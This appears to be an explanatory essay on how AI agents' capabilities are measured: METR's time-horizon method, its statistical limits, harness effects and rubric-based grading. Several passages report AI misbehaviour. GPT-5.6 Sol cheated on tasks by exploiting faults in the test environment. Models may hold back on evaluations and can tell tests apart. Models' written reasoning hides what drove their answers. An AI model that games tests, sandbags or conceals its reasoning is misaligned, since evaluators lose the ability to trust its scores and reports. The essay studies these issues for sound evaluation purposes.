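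METR ignores failed human attempts when it rates a task's length. If two people finish a task in three hours and three others give up after six, its rating is still three hours. In defense of this choice, Kwa and colleagues point out that many contractors failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early. They concede that ignoring failures makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because people often fail more than half of their attempts at them.

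An AI agent attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits this curve to the agent's results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* the human time of the task, *h* the agent's 50% horizon and *β* the slope, which is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Each task from a family of *n* has a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

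Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. For the agent to have that chance, a task must be 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 60 minutes, so the 80% horizon is 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. The same curve predicts success on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

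Taken literally, the fitted curve also gives a 99% horizon of 18 seconds, but METR does not report such figures. In a note for METR on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon is not measured independently, since METR reads it off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon.

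If every agent had the same slope, this formula would be the Rasch model, except that task difficulty would come from human working time instead of the agents' results. But METR gives each agent its own slope, so the ranking of two agents can depend on task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file. The 50% horizon is 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, yet their 80% horizons are almost equal, at about 70 and 66 minutes. From these figures, their curves cross at a little under an hour, and GPT-5.2 is ahead on shorter tasks. The difference in slope may be noise, however. In a second note for METR (2026), on modelling choices, Alexander Barry found that a single slope for all agents gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fit.

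### What human time adds to an ability scale

In the Rasch model, researchers can choose the zero point and the unit of ability freely, so a buyer can't interpret an ability of 1.3 logits without a list of tasks of similar difficulty. METR ties ability to human working time, a quantity people already understand. Nguyen and Fithian call this approach capability anchoring and name the Lexile Framework for reading as a precedent. Its makers put readers and texts on one scale and compute a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and how common its words are. A teacher can then choose a book for a pupil even if nobody has tested pupils on it.

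Human time could do the same for engineering tasks. A company that knows how long a job takes its programmers could look up the chance that an agent will finish it. For this to work, human time has to predict how hard a task is for an AI, just as sentence length and word frequency have to predict how hard a text is to read.

Kwa warns against two misreadings of the unit. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. It also doesn't mean a company can hand an agent every job that takes a person less than two hours, because some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

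The unit is most useful for measuring growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Poleg, who tracks METR's current results file, gives about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. These rates are more certain than any single horizon. If METR had rated every task at twice its true length, all horizons would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. A sample of unusually easy tasks would likewise raise the estimates for all models together.

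### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, whether from 3 seconds to 6 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls. The data determine its shape, which is the same for all AIs.

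Their first model changes nothing else. The second is an item response model, in which each task has a difficulty of its own:

difficulty = *f*(log₂ *t*) + family effect + task effect

Here *f* is the spline. The family effect accounts for groups of similar tasks that are all easier or harder than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for single tasks. The model also allows for similar results when one agent repeats a task.

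In both models, the spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes people 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes them 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend wasn't an accident of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. They scored the predictions with four penalties, such as the squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, and weighted the tasks in three ways, which gave 12 comparisons. Both of their models beat METR's formula with a common slope on all 12, and that formula beat METR's standard one on 11. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2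 to 15 minutes, mainly models of the GPT-4 era, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the correction matters little for current models.

This can be consistent with the straight-line fit in *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026). *BRIDGE* estimated task difficulty from AI results alone, using METR's older set of 170 tasks together with other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variance. But the tasks range from seconds to many hours, so a line can fit well even if part of the relationship is flat, and *BRIDGE* did not test the line against a curve. The best AI model in *BRIDGE* has a horizon of about two hours, while METR's data file gives 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which *BRIDGE* ranks above Gemini 3 Pro. Both METR and *BRIDGE*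 find steady exponential growth, but the agreement is only partly independent because *BRIDGE* took its time scale from METR's tasks.

Nobody has established why the stretch is flat. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that share varies between tasks for reasons that don't affect an AI, human time is a poor measure of difficulty at these lengths, and the curve flattens. A constant overhead would instead make the curve steeper. If every task included four minutes of reading, tasks of 5 and 10 minutes would contain 1 and 6 minutes of actual work, a sixfold difference, although their total times differ only twofold.

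### Repeated runs that agree

METR's formula treats each run as independent. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, six runs would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. They would agree far more often on tasks much shorter or longer than the agent's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, averaged over all tasks and AIs, about 60% of the sets of runs should be unanimous, but 83% were.

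*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A 50% horizon therefore mostly measures the share of tasks of that length that an agent can do. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed is unlikely to help much. By the formula for related test-takers, six repeated runs with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The tasks that GPT-5 always solves take people about as long as those it never solves, so something other than length must separate them.

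### A length or an ability

Human working time is a ratio scale, so an agent with a four-hour horizon can do tasks twice as long as an agent with a two-hour horizon can, at the same 50% success rate. This doesn't mean the first agent has twice the ability, or even that each doubling of the horizon is an equal gain in ability. In the Rasch model, equal gains in ability are equal changes in the log-odds of success, and these correspond to equal multiples of time only where difficulty is linear in the logarithm of time.

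Hypothetical slopes show how much the bend could matter. A tenfold rise in an agent's horizon is 3.32 doublings. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, that rise takes the agent's chance of success on tasks at its old horizon from 50% to 88%. If the slope in the flat stretch is 0.1, the same rise there takes the chance from 50% to only 58%.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared the ability estimates from their second model with METR's published horizons. Once rescaled with two constants, the estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996). Such a high figure is partly to be expected, because both series come from the same results and rise steadily from one leading model to the next. But the rescaled estimates were visibly closer to METR's values than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model were.

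The algebra shows why this can happen. In METR's formula with a common slope, the logarithm of the horizon is the ability divided by *β*. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, the inverse of *f* converts that quotient into time. METR's straight line omits the bend, but this changes each ability estimate little, because the estimate depends on an AI's results on all 228 tasks and the bend affects only some of them. METR's numbers may therefore be good estimates of ability but give the wrong number of minutes for the models in the flat stretch.

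For those models, users of the chart have to choose between reading it as a scale of ability and reading it as task lengths. METR's published values are close to an interval scale of ability, so equal multiples are roughly equal gains, but they are not accurate task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons are better estimates of task length, but equal multiples of them aren't equal gains. Outside the flat stretch, the relationship is nearly straight, and both readings hold approximately. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, because neither statistical model uses the release dates.

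### Five questions about an anchored scale

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions to ask of any scale that ties AI ability to an outside quantity. Here they are with human time as that quantity:

1. Are the tasks representative of real ones, so that solving them shows the capability we care about?
2. Do one number for a task's difficulty and one for an AI's ability describe the results well, or would more numbers or another formula do much better?
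3. Does human time have an objective meaning that is the same for every task and captures something we want to know, and has anyone measured it well?
4. Does human time predict how difficult tasks are for AIs?
5. Is the relationship between time and difficulty the same along the whole scale, so that equal differences between AIs mean the same everywhere, and if not, can we correct for that?

Their own analysis addresses only the last two questions. On METR's tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons inside that range aren't directly comparable with horizons outside it. They assume favourable answers to the first three questions, on which there is evidence from elsewhere.

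Kwa and colleagues note that METR's tasks differ from most engineering work in that a program can score all of them, none involves other people or agents, and a single mistake is rarely fatal. They rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment. AIs did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's doubling time may therefore apply to ordinary work better than its horizons do, although even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring.

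METR also has no precise definition of the tasks it samples from, which weakens the step that Kane calls generalization. For version 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the changes to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs, and acknowledges that it chose the tasks without rigid criteria.

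### Whose working time

A time horizon depends on whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from one of METR's own projects and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One issue, involving an error message about a missing file, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AIs performed about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The sample was tiny, but if the ratio held generally, a horizon of 60 minutes would correspond to between 3 and 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. METR now advises readers to think of the human in the comparison as a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

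In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) applied METR's formula to 50 problems from a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by programming, but they used the five fastest human solvers as the standard. The best AIs had horizons of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours. Their horizons would have been longer if measured against typical solvers, who take more time on the same problems. The website also counts time from a problem's publication, so some of the recorded hours may not be working time. Horizons from this test and from METR are both in hours, but they can't be meaningfully compared without a way to convert between them.

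### Where human time predicts poorly

Kwa reports that AIs' time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models perceive images poorly, while horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. Human time may still order tasks correctly within each field, but the conversion from time to difficulty differs, so measurement invariance fails between fields rather than between groups of test-takers. Someone who applied the software curve to clicking through web forms would greatly overestimate the agent's chance of success.

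Nguyen and Fithian cite two other cases, in which human time hardly predicts success even within a field. Kwa and Vincent Cheng, in a 2025 follow-up study for METR, found a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and concluded that the time horizon wasn't a sound measure there. Matthias Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time was a weak predictor on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A 50% horizon is of little use when the success rate falls so little as tasks get longer. For example, if an agent succeeded on 55% of ten-minute tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks, a slight improvement on all of them would raise its horizon from about an hour and a quarter to many hours.

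SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs, each with the price the client paid. OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, even though one would expect price to reflect the hours of work. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Price may be a poor substitute for time, or the jobs may differ in ways that affect an AI's success more than their length does.

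### How the estimate depends on the model

Barry's note for METR demonstrates a defect in the standard formula. He took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered agent did at least as well on every task, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original agent had failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures flattened the fitted curve, which raised its predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without them, the curve could be steeper.

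This violates the representation condition, which requires that an agent that does at least as well as another on every task not get a lower number. If all agents share a slope and that slope stays fixed, extra successes can only raise an agent's horizon.

Other reasonable choices also reduce the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard formula | 12 hours |
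| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks and correction for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Better results on public tasks than on private ones can be a sign of contamination. Most of the drop in the estimate for private tasks comes from leaving out the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 solved several of these every time, while its predecessor often failed them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the problems, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is just good at this kind of problem. Either way, a handful of tasks can change the estimate by several hours.

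The correction for errors in task length is necessary because human times are noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest ratings will be there because someone overestimated them. If a task rated at 16 hours really takes six, an agent that solves it gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. He calls the result very uncertain. When he added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

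All of these values lie within METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The interval reflects the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error.

Barry's alternative curves mostly raise the 80% horizons, sometimes doubling them. But Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), concludes that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because it doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. This is hard to reconcile with Barry's results. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the curve already averages over that variation, if imperfectly. Barry also tried simple moving averages of the success rate, and for Opus 4.6 all his methods gave 80% horizons within about a factor of two of one another.

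Moss is more convincing on forecasts. Using an item response model, he found that four growth curves fitted the existing data equally well but led to very different predictions. With steady exponential growth, AIs would reach a horizon of 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. With one of the accelerating curves, they would reach it between mid-2028 and early 2032.

### The shortage of long tasks

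Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks have a rating of eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. Even if the 31 tasks were independent, an agent that solves about half of them would have a standard error of 9 percentage points on that share. Opus 4.6's horizons imply a slope of about 0.41. At that gentle slope, 9 points correspond to a factor of about 1.8 in the horizon. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned on its results page that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

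METR added that warning with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was still the last update logged in the data file when Metavert read it on 6 October 2026, and METR's *Notes*, an index of its shorter research updates, lists no later measurement. METR did publish three alternative horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but it doesn't regard them as robust. Estimates for GPT-6 Astra come from a different kind of test, in which the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts this horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a set of tasks that is also close to saturation, and cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

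Longer tasks are expensive to build and time, and they may not fit the same scale as shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between time and difficulty should stay straight beyond 30 hours. If it flattens, small gains in ability would lengthen horizons greatly, and if it steepens, even large gains would barely lengthen them. A model that assumes a straight line would miss either change. Kwa adds that most human projects that last months involve working with other people, which none of METR's tasks do. To measure a three-year horizon, METR would first have to decide whether the agent gets the feedback a manager would give an employee over that time.

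## Cheating and harnesses: what a score is a score of

In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mainly on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

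| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, so the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as about 20 months of progress.

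METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### What each scoring rule measures

If cheating counts as failure, the score measures the ability to solve tasks within the rules. An employer may want this measure, because an agent that breaks rules to finish a job isn't much use. But a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit for its skill, so a low score can reflect either limited ability or a tendency to cheat.

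If cheating counts as success, the score measures the ability to get a pass by any means. Finding faults in a test environment takes engineering skill, which a regulator concerned with cybersecurity might want to measure. But a model that exploits a fault in a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of engineering. The 270-hour estimate is also nine times the length of METR's longest task.

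Discarding the runs seems neutral, but it relies on an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose that an agent makes *n* runs, of which *s* are honest successes and *c* involve cheating. The success rate is *s*/*n* if cheating counts as failure, *s*/(*n* − *c*) if the evaluator discards those runs, and (*s* + *c*)/*n* if cheating counts as success. In a hypothetical example, an agent working honestly would succeed in 30% of its runs on a set of long tasks:

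| When the agent cheats | Counted as failure | Discarded | Counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| In half of the runs it would otherwise fail | 30% | 46% | 65% |
| In half of all runs, whatever it would otherwise achieve | 15% | 30% | 65% |

METR's standard rule is right in the first case, and discarding cheating runs is right in the second. We can't tell from the run records which case applies, because we can't observe how a cheating run would have ended without the cheating.

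Discarding runs can also remove whole tasks. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, and if the agent cheats every time, that task has no result. This happened with several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, the remaining tasks are unusually easy for it, and its estimated horizon is too long. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

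Evaluators could replace the assumption with data by repairing the faults and running the same tasks again. They could also tell the model more clearly what is allowed, since METR believes that the harness's prompts and the task wording affect how often a model cheats. Neither step helps with undetected cheating, which counts as success under all three scoring rules.

METR has since extended its measurements in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as much longer and more open-ended. Longer tasks should make the estimates less dependent on a handful of results, but evaluators will still have to decide how to score cheating.

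### How a test-taker reached the answer

The joint *Standards* of the American testing bodies use a test of mathematical reasoning to show why response processes matter for validity. If pupils apply a memorised procedure that works only for the questions on the test, their correct answers are poor evidence that they can reason. Testers check how people reach their answers by asking them to think aloud, looking at their rough work or recording how long they spend on each question.

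Evaluators of AI agents usually have much more evidence than an examiner who sees only a pupil's answer sheet, because a transcript records each command the agent ran, the files it opened and the output it received. According to its results page, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs.

Transcripts can also show that a failure wasn't the agent's fault. In a note for METR (2026) comparing harnesses, Nikola Jurkovic examined tasks on which the coding products Claude Code and Codex had done much worse than METR's own harnesses. In some runs, the scoring program had rejected correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks, so he rescored them. Other failures did reflect the agent's engineering. In several runs of a task that limited the number of queries to a function, Claude Opus 4.5 used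 up most of them with a script that didn't print the results.

A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than its actions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. These were older models. People also misjudge the causes of their own answers, but they usually haven't been trained on millions of examples of what good reasoning looks like.

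Training can also change how much control a model has over its written reasoning. METR trained four models on small sets of examples that followed instructions about what to write in their reasoning. On different tasks, the models then followed such instructions an average of 8.8% of the time, up from 2.9%. They still mostly couldn't shape their reasoning on request, but the training had been light. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

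To decide whether a run broke the rules, it is often enough to see that the agent opened a file it wasn't allowed to read. Whether the agent understood that this was forbidden is harder to tell from a transcript, but it matters for predicting how the agent will behave elsewhere. Memorised fixes are harder to detect than rule-breaking, because an agent that remembers a fix may open the right file and edit the right line just as a skilled engineer would. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered Django's `edit_only` parameter, but another model could use such a memory without mentioning it.

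### Best performance and everyday performance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach, in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*, distinguished between maximal performance, what people can do when they try their hardest, and typical performance, what they usually do. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli (1988) later measured both in supermarket cashiers, comparing their speed on a timed test with their usual speed at the till. The correlation was weak, so the fastest cashiers on the test were often not the fastest at work. According to Sackett and colleagues, performance is maximal only when people know they are being assessed, accept the instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep up the effort.

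AI evaluators mostly aim for maximal performance. METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes problems that cause spurious failures. It then runs the main test and afterwards checks whether the model's token budget, the amount of text it could read and write, was large enough. An applicant taking an aptitude test has to supply the motivation, but much of the effort in testing a model comes from the evaluators, whose choice of settings also affects the result.

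It is uncertain whether models meet the other conditions. People usually work harder when they know they are being assessed, but models may not. METR warns in its progress report that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and its monitors look for deliberate underperformance as well as cheating. In a November 2026 note for METR, Uzay Girit and two colleagues found that recent models were getting better at distinguishing alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, from capability tests. A model would need to recognise a capability test to hold back selectively, but the finding doesn't show that models underperform on purpose.

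If an agent succeeds without cheating, it can do the task under at least some conditions, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't find those conditions. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the most a model could do, which is what a regulator needs to know. A company that will use the agent with ordinary prompts and little adjustment may get worse results than the test suggests.

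Figures from everyday use do look lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of less than about three hours, compared with METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol even when cheating counts as failure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as proof that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

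However, the difference may have little to do with effort. OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's, and OpenAI estimated their length and the agents' success differently. Results also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. To separate typical from maximal performance, researchers would have to give the same tasks to the same model twice, once with ordinary prompts and settings and once after careful preparation.

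### How much the harness changes the score

METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate for one harness, and different prompts might have changed it. The same problem affects ordinary scores. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, argue that benchmark scores describe a whole system, although people usually attribute them to the model. All of them work at Tessl, which develops tools for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in the parts of the system other than the model.

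Their main evidence comes from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, where nine teams had submitted results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. These are five of the nine:

| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% ± 1.6 |
| Capy | 75.3% ± 2.4 |
| Droid | 69.9% ± 2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Code | 58.0% ± 2.9 |

The best and worst results are 21.8 points apart, far more than the stated errors can explain. The gap between extremes exaggerates the usual effect, but two harnesses picked at random from the nine still differ by about 8 points on average. But the leaderboard is not a controlled experiment. Teams choose which results to submit, and some may have adapted their harness to the benchmark. They may also have used different settings for how much computation the model spends on an answer, which Gorinova and colleagues mention as another source of variation.

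Gorinova and colleagues also cite practitioners' reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gained or lost 4 to 10 points on SWE-bench Verified when the harness changed. The AI company AI21 found in more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs that computing resources and random seeds changed the pass rate even when the model and harness stayed the same. Gorinova and colleagues call these changes material but don't give their size. They also refer to a benchmark that measures how much agents benefit from context, meaning the documents and instructions they receive for a task, but again give no figure.

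How a harness connects to a benchmark can affect its score more than the harness's design does. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a case in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point difference comes from the connection, so it is construct-irrelevant variance whether one wants to measure the model or the product.

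METR found much smaller effects in its own comparison. Jurkovic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. He tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. He then resampled the data many times and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

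METR's estimates are too uncertain to rule out moderate differences between the harnesses. But the results fit the Terminal-Bench leaderboard better than one might expect, since Claude Code has the lowest score there even though Anthropic makes both the harness and the model. Jurkovic suggests that products like Claude Code are designed for a person who checks in regularly. METR's tests had no such person, but GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering further help.

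### No harness is best for every model

The best harness seems to depend on the model, which suggests that Ge and colleagues' assumption that a good harness helps every model equally is not exactly right. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that no harness led consistently on its hard tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, compared four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was better for all four. The effect of the harness also differed between scientific fields.

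*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and gives mixed evidence on whether stronger models depend less on their harness. With a threshold of 80% of full credit, the scores of better models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted, there was hardly any relationship (0.16). A good model may be able to complete most of a task in any harness but need a suitable one to finish it, although ten models are too few to be confident about this.

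The choice of model still matters more overall. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated separate effects for models and harnesses across many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects. That ratio depends on which models are compared, since including a few weak ones widens the range. For a buyer choosing between two leading models, the harness may matter more. The top five agents on SWE-bench Verified were once within 2.4 points of each other, while harnesses on Terminal-Bench differed by an average of 8 points.

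### Fixing the harness or letting it vary

One can argue that evaluators should give every model the same harness, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a better score comes from the model. A researcher testing a new training method needs this kind of comparison, and so does a company choosing a model for a harness it has built.

The opposing argument is that few people use a model in a research harness. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post about the time horizon, attributes much of the recent improvement in practical coding to Claude Code and Codex, and says that METR misses it by not testing models in them, though METR had tested both, beginning with Claude Code in April 2025. The post's broader point still holds, because a developer who pays for Claude Code gets a model and a harness together. That developer also cares about cost, time and supervision,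 and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a score listed under a model's name doesn't reveal these. In one comparison on Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 52.1% of the tasks with a harness that used 256.9 million input tokens, and 57.8% with another that used 3.9 million.

Both kinds of comparison can be correct and still rank models differently. Suppose that model A solves 60% of tasks in a shared harness and 75% in its maker's own, while model B solves 65% and 70%. B is better in the shared harness, but A's maker sells the better product. A shared harness may also suit one model better than another, in which case measurement invariance between the models fails. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

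A regulator wants to know the highest score a model could get in any harness people could build, because users aren't limited to the harnesses that exist today. Testing more harnesses can raise the best score found so far, but it can't establish that this score is the maximum.

Testing every model in several harnesses would answer both the researcher's question and the buyer's. Ge and colleagues put one run of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so testing ten models in seven harnesses would cost about $25,000 to $35,000, and new releases would soon make the results out of date. Gorinova and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, in which anyone who submits a score would name the model and the versions of the harness, environment and dataset, and would report at least one further result with something other than the model changed.

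## Work judged by rubrics and experts

A grader can change an agent's score just as a harness can, especially when grading takes judgment. Test suites can't measure some parts of the construct, such as whether code is readable or whether an explanation of a program is complete. To grade these, benchmark builders write a rubric, a list of criteria that good work should meet. They usually have a language model apply it, and the model can make mistakes.

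### From a list of criteria to a score

In FrontierCode, some rubric items are "blockers", faults for which a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch. The others carry weights that the maintainer chooses. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets the share of the total weight it has earned. A model's average score is therefore

average score = pass rate × average score of the passing patches.

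A model that clears the blockers 50% of the time, with those patches averaging 80%, gets the same 40% score as one that clears them 80% of the time, with those patches averaging 50%. A company willing to tidy up code itself should prefer the second model. Lu and colleagues publish both the pass rate and the score, but the chart in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows only the score.

The score also depends on which tasks it includes. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Each figure is an average of five runs at the reasoning setting where the model did best. Picking the best of several noisy averages makes scores slightly too high, and the effect is larger for models with more settings.

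Many of the rubric items don't need a judge. One kind runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on the broken code doesn't detect the bug. For another kind, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording the agent chose before they are run. This prevents some unfair rejections, such as failing a patch for not using `get_annotation`, a function name that SWE-bench's tests required but the issue never mentioned. However, the model might also change a test so much that a wrong patch passes. For code quality, a language model scores the patch against a criterion written in plain English, and the score has to reach a threshold.

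To find weak criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference and checks that it isn't rejected. They also write four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. These checks can reveal a badly worded criterion, but they can't show whether another maintainer would have chosen the same criteria.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses only yes-or-no rubric items, and a model judges each one separately. The benchmark has three types of task, including refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

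| Type of task | Average number of rubric items | Other checks | Items that must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a code base | 10.5 | None | All |
| Writing tests | 17.1 | The new tests pass on working code and fail on broken code, and the agent lists them accurately | Those on whether the tests cover everything required |
| Refactoring | 17.4 | Old and hidden tests pass | All except those on documentation |

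One item in the public dataset, *SWE Atlas QnA*, is about the storage server MinIO. The answer must report how the server responds to a health check, including the number of disks it needs for writing. Two graders would seldom disagree about whether an answer does this, but they would disagree more often about whether a refactored program is easier to maintain.

For the test-writing tasks, evaluators break the code on purpose. In one case they replaced a function that handles e-mail with one that only returns zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test for messages the program had already seen, where the correct result is also zero, so the test passed even though the function was broken.

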